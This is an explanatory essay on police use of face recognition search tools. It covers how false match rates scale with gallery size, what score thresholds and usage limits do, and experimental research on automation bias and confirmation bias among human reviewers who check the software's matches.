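# Automation bias and confirmation bias in the human use of AI identification tools, and what happens when users override the tools' limits

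## What does an identification tool return, and what is the human meant to do with it?

Police forces, border agencies and some businesses use software to identify strangers. The software compares an image of a face, a fingerprint or a number plate with a database and returns the closest matches. A person should then check the result before anyone acts on it. If the checker misses a wrong match, an officer may stop or arrest someone whose only link to a crime is looking like the person who committed it.

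The human check can be weakened by automation bias, which is trusting a machine's output more than its reliability warrants instead of checking it oneself. It can also be weakened by confirmation bias, which is seeking, interpreting and weighing evidence in ways that fit what one already believes. The check also suffers when users run the tool outside the conditions it needs, such as on a photograph too blurred to search. Most research on these problems concerns face recognition.

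### One search, step by step

When a shop's camera films a theft, for example, an officer picks out a still that shows the thief's face to use as the probe image. The software locates the face and turns it into a template, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from the picture. Developers train the network on many photographs so that pictures of the same person give similar templates, despite changes in lighting, angle or age, and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones.

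The software then compares the probe with the gallery, the database of known people. British police usually use the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. In the simplest design, the software compares the probe with one gallery template at a time, gives each pair a similarity score, and sorts the scores.

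A setting determines how many faces a face recognition search returns. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a slide deck from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these algorithms, describes two arrangements. Police searches have traditionally returned a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight highest-scoring faces, however low their scores. Other systems omit faces that score below a set threshold, so they may return several faces, one, or none.

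A reviewer then compares the software's suggestion with the probe. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a Home Office guide, describes the procedure for England and Wales. As the reviewer, a specially trained operator looks through the list and decides whether any face on it belongs to the person in the probe. If so, the operator passes the match to an investigating officer, who looks at the images again and considers all the available evidence. The reviewer judges only whether the two pictures show the same person, while the investigator must also consider whether that person committed the offence and what should happen next. Elsewhere, one officer may do both jobs.

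The reviewer's task is harder than "confirm or reject" suggests. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people match low-resolution faces, points out that someone working through a candidate list is doing a second one-to-many search by eye, over far fewer faces. The reviewer can pick the wrong person or miss the right one, and sometimes the correct answer is that none of the candidates match.

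Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, note that human reviewers can use marks, scars and tattoos that an algorithm may ignore. They add that many workplaces give this review to staff who have no formal training in comparing faces, or too little time to do it thoroughly.

### Verification, search and live alert

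At a passport gate, the software compares the traveller's face only with the photograph in their passport, which is called one-to-one verification. Nearly all travellers are who they claim to be, and an error usually means that the traveller has to go to a desk where an officer looks at the passport.

A search after a crime is one-to-many, and nobody knows beforehand whether the gallery includes the person in the probe image. British police forces ran 252,798 of these searches in 2024, according to POST. Officers in South Wales and Gwent also search from a phone app to identify someone in front of them who cannot or will not give a name.

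In a live alert system, a camera scans everyone who walks past and the software compares each face with a watchlist, a small gallery of people the police want to find. When a score exceeds the threshold, officers nearby receive the two images, compare them and decide whether to approach. Almost nobody in the crowd is on the list, so even a very small error rate can produce regular false alerts. NIST gives the example of a casino with a watchlist of 500 known cheats and a threshold at which two different people match once in a million comparisons. Each visitor then has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off a false alert, so the staff should expect about five false alerts among 10,000 daily visitors.

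In practice, live alerts can be very accurate. London's Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, and POST reports that 2,067 of them were correct. The alerts led to 962 arrests. The ten false alerts amounted to 0.0003% of the faces scanned.

Fingerprint search follows the same steps, with ridge patterns in place of faces. Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* reports that NIST scores it on the same two errors, missed people and false identifications. A plate reader turns a number plate into text and checks it against a list of wanted vehicles, so a misread character has the effect of a false match. Even a correct reading identifies the vehicle, not its driver.

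### Why a "93% match" is not a 93% probability

Some products display the similarity score as a percentage. A "93% match" does not mean there is a 93 in 100 chance that the two images show the same person, though it is natural to read it that way. Developers choose their own scales. NIST lists some that run from 0 to 1, some from 0 to 100 and some from 300 to 10,000, and warns that no such score can serve as a probability of a match. A threshold that suits one version of an algorithm may not suit the next. Some developers also adjust each score based on the other images in the gallery, so the same two photographs can score differently in two databases.

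The probability that a user actually wants depends on facts that are nowhere in the two images: how many other people the software compared with the probe, and how likely it was at the outset that the right person was among them. Suppose again that different people match once in a million comparisons. Suppose also that the person sought is in the gallery in half of all searches, and that the software always finds them when they are. Against a gallery of 500, the average search returns 0.5 correct matches and 0.0005 false ones, so about 99.9% of reported matches are correct. Against a gallery of 19 million, it returns 0.5 correct matches and 19 false ones, and fewer than 3% are correct. The pair of images on the screen, and its score, could be identical in both cases. (The face at the top of the list would be right more often than the average face on it, but the score does not reveal how much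 more often.)

Percentage thresholds are easy to misread in the same way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union ran members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software at its default threshold of 80%. The software matched 28 of them to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for uses such as law enforcement. That is a reasonable defence of the algorithm, but it also means that the default setting was, by Amazon's own account, wrong for police work.

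### What a large gallery does to a small error rate

A false match is a match reported between images of two different people, and the false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. The rate usually sounds tiny, but a search multiplies it by the size of the gallery. With N images in the gallery and a false match rate of f,

expected false matches per search = N × f

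Take a gallery of 19 million images, somewhat larger than the British one. At a false match rate of one in a million, the search should return about 19 wrong people above the threshold. At one in 100,000 it should return about 190. The chance that at least one wrong person appears is

1 − (1 − f)^N

which is close to N × f when that product is small, as in the casino, and close to certainty in both of these cases. To get the chance down to one search in 300, the false match rate would have to be about one in six billion. This is why Edakoth and colleagues say that a search needs a higher threshold than a passport gate to give the same protection against a false match.

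The calculation assumes that the gallery is a random set of people with one image each, and the second formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent. Real galleries often hold several photographs of the same person, so 19 false matches may involve fewer than 19 people. The false match rate also varies with who is pictured. NIST reports that, at a single threshold, one algorithm falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 with each other about once in 16,000 comparisons, and Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72. A gallery with many people of the same sex, age and ancestry as the person in the probe will therefore give more false matches than the average rate implies. The formulas can also overstate the number of false matches, because some algorithms search an index and never make all N comparisons. NIST has found that for some algorithms the rate of false alarms stays roughly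 flat as the gallery grows. The figure of 19 conveys the scale of the problem but does not predict how any particular product will perform.

If the person sought is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, whatever its score. A system with a high threshold will usually return an empty list, which is the right answer, but a system that returns a fixed-length list of eight faces will still return eight, and human investigators will have to clear them.

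The top-ranked stranger may also look very much like the person being searched for, especially when the software searches more faces. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, built photo lineups in which the "suspect" was a face drawn from galleries of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 images. The larger the gallery, the more often witnesses made a wrong identification, and the more confident they were in it. All three galleries were much smaller than a national database.

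Software may be able to help check whether the top-ranked person is the one in the probe. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes a method for cases where that person has several photographs in the gallery. If the match is correct, the other photographs should rank high too, so their ranks can indicate whether it is. The method still worked on probes with blur, low resolution or sunglasses, but only with newer algorithms.

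### How accurate the algorithms are

The leading algorithms are extremely accurate on good photographs and have been improving for over a decade. By 2018, at least 30 developers had algorithms more accurate than the best one from late 2013 (NIST, 2020). The Federation of American Scientists reports 2025 NIST results in which the best algorithm searched a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots and missed the right person about once in 2,000 searches. Its threshold was strict enough that only about one in 300 searches for someone absent from the gallery returned a false match. By the simple formula, that is roughly one false match in 500 million comparisons, so a large gallery need not produce many wrong faces for the reviewer if the photographs are good and the threshold is high. In one-to-one comparison of mugshots, the leading algorithm on 30 March 2026 missed one match in 500 at a false match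 rate of one in a million.

The best algorithms are still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August that its newest algorithm came first in NIST's mugshot searches, including one against 12 million people, and made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry in searches with border photographs. But a buyer may not get one of the best algorithms. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports on an entry that, in its best category, placed 112th among more than 350 algorithms. It missed about 1.1% of matches between border photographs at the same one-in-a-million rate.

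The *Police use of facial recognition* guide cites National Physical Laboratory tests of the systems that British police use. The Police National Database algorithm found the right person in 99% of searches where a correct match existed. The live system had an 89% chance of recognising someone on a watchlist, and at most a 1 in 6,000 chance of a false alert for a passer-by when the list held 10,000 images.

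Accuracy drops quickly when people are not facing the camera and looking at it, as they were for NIST's mugshots and visa portraits. The algorithm that was most accurate on mugshots missed about one person in 30 when matching kiosk photographs against visa pictures, some 18 times its mugshot rate, and the Federation of American Scientists considers even that a fairly easy test. A shop camera may capture a face from above and at a distance, in bad light, partly under a hood, so the template contains less information about the person. The right person's score then falls, perhaps far enough for a stranger to take their place on a fixed-length list. *Peepers & Pixels* adds that heavy blur or very low resolution can also raise the rate of false identifications.

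It is hard to measure how much worse surveillance stills do, because testing requires a large set of images of people whose identity is already known, and the Federation points out that no such collection exists for difficult conditions. It suggests, without a measurement, that errors may be many orders of magnitude more common than in tightly controlled verification, which would make benchmark figures a poor guide to accuracy on a grainy still. Sharp pictures can also produce false matches. The wide gap that NIST found between Polish men and Nigerian women came from well-lit frontal portraits.

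### The usual limits on a tool

Vendors, police forces and lawmakers attach conditions to the use of these tools for the reasons above. A limit is a condition that must be met for the tool to be reliable or its use lawful, and overriding a limit means knowingly using the tool when that condition is not met. Four kinds of limit are common.

- A minimum image quality for the probe. This guards against searches in which the picture holds too little of the face, so that the right person sinks down the list and chance resemblances rise.
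- A threshold. This guards against a flood of false matches, at a price: a higher setting also misses more of the people whom the police are looking for. British police have argued over where to set it.
- A permitted purpose, meaning rules on whom the police may search for, why, and in which gallery. This guards against unjustified intrusion, but it also limits error, because each extra gallery image is another chance of a false match. POST notes that British forces had run searches on the passport database, which covers over 45 million people. At a false match rate of one in a million, each such search would turn up about 45 wrong ones.
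- A demand for further evidence. This guards against the false match that gets past everything else, including the reviewer. Its usual form is a lead-only rule, under which a match may start an investigation but may not by itself justify an arrest.

Requiring further evidence helps only if that evidence is independent, meaning that its chance of being wrong does not depend on whether the match is wrong. Phone records that place the candidate in another city at the time of the theft are independent. A witness's choice of the candidate's photograph from a lineup may not be, because the software selected that face for its resemblance to the thief's.

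## What are automation bias and confirmation bias?

A human reviewer's verdict may not be independent of the software's result. An operator who knows that the software ranked a face first may accept that face more readily. In that case, the investigator receives the software's answer again, not a second opinion. This problem is called automation bias, a term that comes from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s.

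### Automation bias

Flight computers of that period detected faults and recommended responses. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what people did when the computers were wrong. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, Skitka distinguishes two mistakes. A commission error is following a machine's wrong instruction without checking other available information, or despite that information. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

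In the first experiment, 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events. Skitka told them the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. The aided students missed 2.44 of those six on average, while the students without an aid missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the gauges or the map contradicted. The aided students followed 3.92 of them on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

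These students guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. So people can rely too heavily on a machine even while they underrate its accuracy. Both kinds of error were more common among students who said the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map.

In a face search, accepting a wrong candidate is a commission error. An omission error might be concluding that a thief is not in the gallery because the software left him off a list of eight candidates. Commission errors matter more for wrongful arrests. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) has them in mind when it defines automation bias as examiners relying so heavily on the software's numbers that the technology replaces their judgment when it should add to it.

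Researchers also write about complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey report that complacency appears when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the machine for their attention. An officer is complacent if they stop checking the screen of a live camera system because a passer-by is asking for directions. An officer shows automation bias if they see an alert and approach the person because the system flagged them, without properly comparing the two faces. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Skitka's omission errors could be classed as either.

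### Confirmation bias

In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, Nickerson (1998) uses the term for a tendency, mostly unnoticed by the people who have it, to favour existing beliefs. Someone with confirmation bias thinks they are weighing the evidence fairly, unlike a prosecutor who deliberately and openly presents only one side in court.

Confirmation bias does not require a motive. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, people see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to find the rule that produced them. Many guess "successive even numbers" and test the guess with more triplets of the same kind, such as 8-10-12. The experimenter says that each one fits. But the rule may be "any numbers in increasing order", in which case only a triplet that breaks the guess, such as 3-5-7, can reveal the mistake. The participants have no reason to favor even numbers, and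 an investigator with no grudge against a suspect can make the same mistake.

Nickerson describes part of the error with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

Evidence bears on a hypothesis only to the extent that this ratio differs from 1. People often consider the top half of the ratio and forget the bottom. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of people who steal from the shop live within two miles of it, and so does the software's candidate. If the gallery comes from local arrests, perhaps 50% of the innocent people in it also live that close. The ratio is then 1.2, so the address is very weak evidence, although the 60% alone makes it look incriminating.

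Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013), in *The forensic confirmation bias*, apply the idea to criminal cases. They define the bias more broadly than Nickerson does, to cover the effects of beliefs, expectations, motives and circumstances on how people collect, perceive and interpret evidence. They open with a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Several FBI examiners concluded that it belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim from Oregon who had been on an FBI watch list, and an examiner working for Mayfield's defence agreed. The Spanish authorities then matched the print to another man. Official inquiries listed confirmation bias as a contributing factor, and the US government apologised and paid two million dollars.

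Expectations affect judgments more when the evidence is ambiguous. Kassin and colleagues describe an experiment in which ten Israeli police polygraph examiners scored 14 records that independent raters had found inconclusive. The examiners more often scored a record as deceptive when the experimenters told them that the interviewee had later confessed, and more often as truthful when told that somebody else had confessed. Clear records showed no such effect. A reviewer is therefore probably more open to suggestion when a probe image is blurred than when it is sharp.

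The effect does not always appear. Dutch researchers gave twelve shoe-print examiners and six firearms examiners case descriptions that pointed towards a match, and found no significant influence on their conclusions. The researchers suggested that highly standardised Dutch procedures may have protected the examiners. Kassin and colleagues reply that the descriptions may have been too weak to create a real expectation of guilt. Experiments this small could also easily miss a moderate effect, so the results are inconclusive.

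### How one bias leads to the other

Suppose the software ranks a man called Adam first in a search for a shop thief. The reviewer notices that Adam's ear has a different shape from the thief's, attributes the difference to the camera angle, and reports a match. This is automation bias if the reviewer would have rejected the same two photographs as a match without the ranking.

An investigator learns that Adam was clocked in at a warehouse 40 miles away at the time of the theft, according to his employer's records. The investigator decides that a coworker probably clocked in for Adam, does not call the warehouse, and notes that Adam has an old conviction for shoplifting. This is confirmation bias if the investigator would have taken the same alibi seriously from a man nobody had matched. The software does not directly cause this second mistake. The investigator may never have seen the candidate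 list, and might have treated the alibi just as badly if an informant had supplied the name.

The first mistake created a belief, and the second protected it. A ranking is tentative, since something must come first on every list. Once a reviewer has called the top result a "match", the investigator has a named suspect and may know nothing about the ear. Naming a suspect can itself change an investigation. Kassin and colleagues report an experiment in which participants read a mock police file containing weak circumstantial evidence against one person. Participants who were asked early on to say who had probably done it then looked for evidence that fitted their answer and interpreted what they found to fit it.

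Evidence gathered like this can seem to corroborate the match even though it depends on it. Kassin and colleagues report that this problem has been called a "bias snowball" and an "investigative echo chamber", in which items of evidence seem stronger and more numerous than they are. Other evidence can also influence the face comparison. If the investigator tells the reviewer about Adam's conviction before the reviewer compares the faces, the conviction may affect the comparison, although it has no bearing on facial features.

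### Measuring the shift in a reviewer's judgment

A reviewer who accepts more wrong candidates after seeing the software's answer might have become worse at telling faces apart, or might have become more willing to say "same person". Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, distinguishes these explanations using two rates. The hit rate is the share of same-person pairs that the reviewer calls "same", and the false alarm rate is the share of different-person pairs that the reviewer calls "same".

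The theory assumes that every pair gives the reviewer some impression of resemblance. The impressions vary along one bell curve for same-person pairs and another, lower on the scale, for different-person pairs, and the reviewer says "same" whenever the impression passes some cut-off. Two numbers describe the reviewer:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

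The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two curves, and is zero for someone who is guessing. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A reviewer with a negative criterion tends to answer "same", and one with a positive criterion tends to answer "different".

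Here is an invented reviewer who judges pairs first without advice and then after the software has labelled every pair a match.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Told "match" | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.67 | −0.45 |

The reviewer is as good at telling faces apart as before, but now says "same" on weaker resemblance. Among 100 pairs that show different people, the number of wrong acceptances rises from 20 to 35. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy could easily overlook this, because with equal numbers of both kinds of pair it falls only from 80% to 77.5%. (A reviewer who had stopped looking and simply repeated the software's answer would say "same" to everything, and would have no sensitivity left at all.)

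The shift also changes how strong the reviewer's answer is as evidence. Without advice, the reviewer's "same" has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.20, or 4. After the advice, the ratio is 0.90/0.35, or about 2.6, so an investigator who treats the reviewer as a separate second opinion with the full ratio of 4 overestimates the evidence. A reviewer who says "different" despite the software's label deserves more attention than usual, because that answer divides the odds that the pair shows the same person by 6.5, compared with 4 for an unadvised "different".

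### Errors that resemble these biases

People sometimes confuse strangers who look very alike, even without software. The invented reviewer made 20 false alarms per 100 different-person pairs before seeing the software's advice and 35 afterward, so only 15 of the 35 are due to the advice. Experiments can measure automation bias because they compare groups. A real case involves just one decision, and there is usually no way to know whether the reviewer would have made the same mistake unaided. A single wrongful arrest in which an officer trusted a wrong match is therefore consistent with automation bias but does not prove it.

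Carelessness is harder to separate from automation bias, because much of the bias seems to consist of not looking. But in Skitka's first experiment, students from the same pool who used the same joystick and gauges without an aid missed almost nothing, so the aided students' omissions did not come from a general lack of care. In a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, Skitka told one group that they *must* check every instruction. They still obeyed 3.31 of six wrong instructions on average, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 obeyed by students told only that they *could* check.

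An officer who knowingly presents a weak match as strong, or knowingly runs a search on a picture that the tool cannot handle, is acting in bad faith, which is different from either bias. Nickerson concedes that deliberate and unwitting selection are difficult to tell apart in practice. The distinction still matters because hiding the software's scores from a reviewer might reduce automation bias but would not stop an officer who intends to mislead a court.

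### Is it irrational to follow an accurate machine?

It seems odd to call reliance on an accurate machine a bias, since people who rely on one will usually be right. Skitka's results support this objection, because the aid prevented more errors than it caused. Over all 100 events, including those on which the aid failed, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 on average, and students without it to 83.68.

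Signal detection theory can say how far a reviewer should defer. If the two bell curves have the same width, and p is the share of the software's suggestions that are correct, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d'

A criterion of −0.45 is optimal for the invented reviewer if about 68% of suggestions are correct, so the shift in the table could be reasonable, and a negative criterion alone does not show bias. But this formula treats a wrong acceptance as no worse than a missed match. If a wrong acceptance is ten times as bad, (1 − p)/p has to be multiplied by ten, and the same shift is justified only if about 95% of suggestions are correct.

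Deferring to the software is therefore sensible when the reviewer knows how often it is right in searches like the current one and has no better evidence. Police reviewers often do not know this, because accuracy depends on the size of the gallery and the quality of the probe image as well as on the algorithm.

Deference is also a mistake when better evidence is within reach, as it was for Skitka's students, who knew that the gauges were always right. One could still defend their deference, because looking at the gauges took attention away from the joystick, the aid was right 94% of the time, and nobody is hurt when a simulated gauge stays in the red. Skitka's later experiments more or less removed the need to divide attention, so they help show whether it explained the errors. She asked 70 students to imagine an aircraft in trouble, with the computer indicating a fault in one engine and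 the gauges indicating a fault in the other, and told them how reliable each source was. The students generally chose the more reliable source. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), their average was 0.01. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

Skitka concludes that the students in the flight simulator failed to check the gauges before acting, rather than weighing them against the aid and preferring the aid. Imagined choices are weaker evidence than behaviour under pressure, but the conclusion seems plausible.

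In the car and power plant scenarios, people also leaned towards whichever source indicated that they should act, whether it was the computer or a gauge. Since the aid in the simulator typically recommended an action, some of the commission errors there may reflect a preference for acting over waiting. A face match is similarly slanted towards action because, unlike a result of "none of these", it gives an officer something to do.

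The comparison with cockpits is imperfect because a reviewer has no infallible gauge to consult, only two photographs that the software has already compared. But the strongest reason not to defer to the software in a face search is that the reviewer's role is to check its answer. Someone who only wants the best guess about who is in the picture should weigh the software's answer according to its reliability. If a reviewer does the same, and the investigator then adds the reviewer's verdict to the software's answer, the investigator counts the same evidence twice. Each of them may be reasoning sensibly with the information they have, yet the case against Adam looks stronger than it is. Deferring also saves the reviewer the effort of a careful comparison, while Adam suffers the consequences if the match is wrong.

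### Distrust and selective acceptance

People also err in the other direction. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment over an algorithm's even when the evidence clearly shows the algorithm is more accurate. A reviewer with this tendency would overrule correct matches, leaving offenders unidentified. The paper says the type of task and the level of automation indicate which tendency is likely to dominate. Complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others for decisions has reduced it.

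Others may accept a machine's advice only when it suits them, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call selective adherence. They gave Dutch citizens a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and said it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, which the researchers interpreted as no evidence of automation bias. This does not contradict Skitka, who compared people with an aid to people without one, because participants may defer to an algorithm and an expert equally and still defer too much to both.

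In a second experiment they varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The pattern did not recur in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm for childcare benefits, had made officials more alert to the danger. The scandal may not be the reason, though, because the participants in the earlier experiments were not civil servants.

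In face review, selective adherence would mean accepting weak matches to people who fit the reviewer's idea of a thief and doubting good matches to people who do not. Such a reviewer could have a criterion of −0.45 for one group and +0.45 for the other. Reporting only the average, which is zero, would hide this bias.

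## How well can people spot a false match when the machine's answer is hidden?

Measuring how much the software's answer sways reviewers requires knowing how well they do without it. In the experiments below, people compare faces without seeing a score, ranking or verdict. They make many mistakes, though some people make far fewer than others.

### Why strangers are hard to match

Few people ever have to match photographs of strangers in daily life, and the difficulty often surprises those who take part in experiments. People recognise their friends in bad photographs, at odd angles and after many years, which may be why they expect to be good at matching strangers too. But they have already seen how much a friend's face varies with lighting and mood. When they compare two photographs of unfamiliar faces, they have to work out whether a difference around the jaw comes from the lens, the lighting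 and ten years of ageing, or from there being two people.

Average accuracy in laboratory tests of face matching often falls between 60% and 90%, according to *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2026). In these tests, people see both pictures at once, the pictures are usually sharp, and there is often no time limit. In *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, Dooley, Downing and colleagues (2021) tested 545 American adults on photographs of celebrities. The participants judged 78.9% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When they had to find the right person among nine faces of the same sex and similar skin type, they were right 68.3% of the time. They did slightly better on faces of their own sex and skin type, but accuracy varied more with the sex and skin type of the person pictured. On the nine-face task, they correctly identified about 78.3% of light-skinned men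 and 55.5% of dark-skinned women. Some participants may have recognised some of the celebrities, which could have raised these figures.

Checking faces for a living does not seem to make people much better at spotting false matches. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. In a second test, with photographs only, they did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but they were not the ones with the longest service or the most training.

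A search makes the task even harder because the software picks out the strangers in the gallery who look most like the probe. An officer who stops a passer-by near the shop will rarely meet a stranger who looks so much like the thief.

### The strangers that good software confuses

People's accuracy on random pairs of strangers is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy on false matches. Edakoth and colleagues, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, tested people on false matches from four commercial algorithms. They started with 2,290 passport-style photographs of 2,087 people. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that gave false match rates of one in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million. They then sorted the algorithm's false matches into three levels according to which thresholds each pair would pass. After removing twins, they took the three highest-scoring pairs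 at each level, with one substitution to avoid showing the same person twice. They added the three true matches with the lowest scores above the strictest threshold.

Each of 801 volunteers judged the twelve pairs from one algorithm, in random order. They had no training in comparing faces and no time limit, and they did not see the algorithm's decisions. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain that the pictures showed different people to certain that they showed the same person. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

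| Level | False match rate | Wrongly accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Medium | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Higher | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The 10% can be calculated from the d' and c in the same row. The volunteers recognised only 67% of the true matches. Most of the change is between the medium and higher levels, and the confidence intervals for d' at the lower and medium levels overlap.

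At the highest level, the share of false matches that volunteers caught fell from about 91% to 79%, and the share they missed more than doubled. Edakoth and colleagues mistakenly write in their discussion that detection rates fell by more than half. Catching 79% is a respectable result, since the volunteers were untrained and these were the hardest errors in the test.

The simpler reading of the fall in c is that the volunteers kept the same cut-off for saying "same" while the strangers in the harder pairs looked more alike. That would move the bell curve for different-person pairs towards the one for same-person pairs, and the midpoint between the curves would move with it, lowering c. Edakoth and colleagues instead describe the fall as reviewers using a less conservative criterion for the hardest pairs. But the volunteers saw all the pairs mixed together and could not tell which level a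 pair came from, and the calculation uses the same 67% hit rate in every row.

A verdict of "same" from one of these volunteers has a likelihood ratio of about 8 (0.67/0.085) at the lower level and about 3 (0.67/0.21) at the higher level, so it gives an investigator weaker evidence of a match at the higher level.

### What a stricter threshold does to the human check

A stricter threshold leaves fewer false matches, and those it leaves are harder for a person to catch. The size of the two effects is worth working out. Suppose that the software makes a million comparisons between different people. With a threshold at which one in 1,000 is a false match, it reports 1,000 wrong pairs, and at the error rates in the table the volunteers would accept about 88 of them. With a threshold of one in 100,000 it reports ten wrong pairs, and they would accept about two. (This assumes they do no worse on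 the rare pairs beyond one in a million, which is probably generous.)

The stricter setting therefore still leads to far fewer wrong acceptances. Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings raise the risk in high-security work such as policing, which is true for each false match that reaches a reviewer but not for the total. Reviewers catch a smaller share of the false matches that pass the stricter threshold, so human review is not the fixed safety margin it is commonly assumed to be. The stricter threshold cuts the software's false matches a hundredfold, but it cuts wrong acceptances after review only about fortyfold. Applying the 8.5% error rate from easy false matches to the ten hard ones would predict fewer than one wrong acceptance, when the better estimate is two.

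The four algorithms had similar accuracy by themselves, but reviewers found some algorithms' false matches harder to spot than others'. At the higher level, d' ranged from 1.06 to 1.44. That corresponds to wrong acceptance rates of about 17% for the two algorithms whose errors were easiest to detect and about 29% for the one whose errors were hardest. These comparisons rest on three pairs of faces per algorithm, so one unusually similar pair could account for much of the gap, regardless of the number of volunteers. The finding justifies a bigger test but is only weak evidence for preferring one vendor.

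Other features of the experiment could have pushed the error rates in either direction. The researchers deliberately chose the closest pairs at each level, so the volunteers did worse than they would have on typical false matches. The true matches were the software's least certain ones, so 67% is probably too low for true matches in general. Nine of every twelve pairs showed different people, which may have made the volunteers more likely to answer "different". In the other direction, every photograph was sharp, frontal and evenly lit, and a gallery of about 2,000 people has far fewer close lookalikes than a national database. The volunteers also judged one pair at a time instead of searching a list. On balance, I would not expect untrained police reviewers working from camera stills to reach 79%, but nobody has measured this with these algorithms.

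Untrained people can catch most of the errors of software that is much more accurate than they are, probably because people and software judge different pairs of strangers to be similar. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) compared human judgments with those of ten openly available neural networks. People and networks tended to agree about which pairs looked most alike when both pictures showed the same person. They tended to disagree when the pictures showed different people, with an average correlation of −0.19, so the networks scored pairs that looked less alike to people as somewhat more alike.

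That result comes from only seven pairs of different people, in a test designed to be hard for humans. In the newer experiment, volunteers did find strangers harder to tell apart when the software had given them high similarity scores. People and software therefore confuse some of the same faces, and this overlap seems to be largest among the closest look-alikes. Where their judgments differ, people can still help even if they are less accurate than the software. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, found that people somewhat less accurate than the machine could improve on its accuracy when both judged separately.

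### Picking one face from a list of eight

Police reviewers often face a list of candidates, which gives them more ways to be wrong. The best-known test of this task is an older study, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), which used real Australian passport photographs and the type of software that the passport office used to look for fraud. For each applicant, the software searched over a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. On half the lists, the researchers replaced the weakest candidate with an earlier picture of the applicant. They shuffled the order so that a face's position gave no clue to the answer, then asked people to pick the applicant or say that the applicant was absent.

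In a first experiment, 36 students with no time limit on each list correctly judged 45% of the lists for adults and 39% of those for children. A second experiment allowed 18 seconds a list. The 48 untrained participants got 47.6% right, and the 24 passport staff, who checked such lists every day, got 48.1%. The seven specialist examiners, who investigated suspected fraud, got 69.1%.

Half the lists did not include the applicant, so a person who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50%. The passport staff, who had been in their jobs for eight years on average, scored slightly below that. The staff were still doing something useful, because always answering "absent" would never catch a fraudster, but they also named many wrong people.

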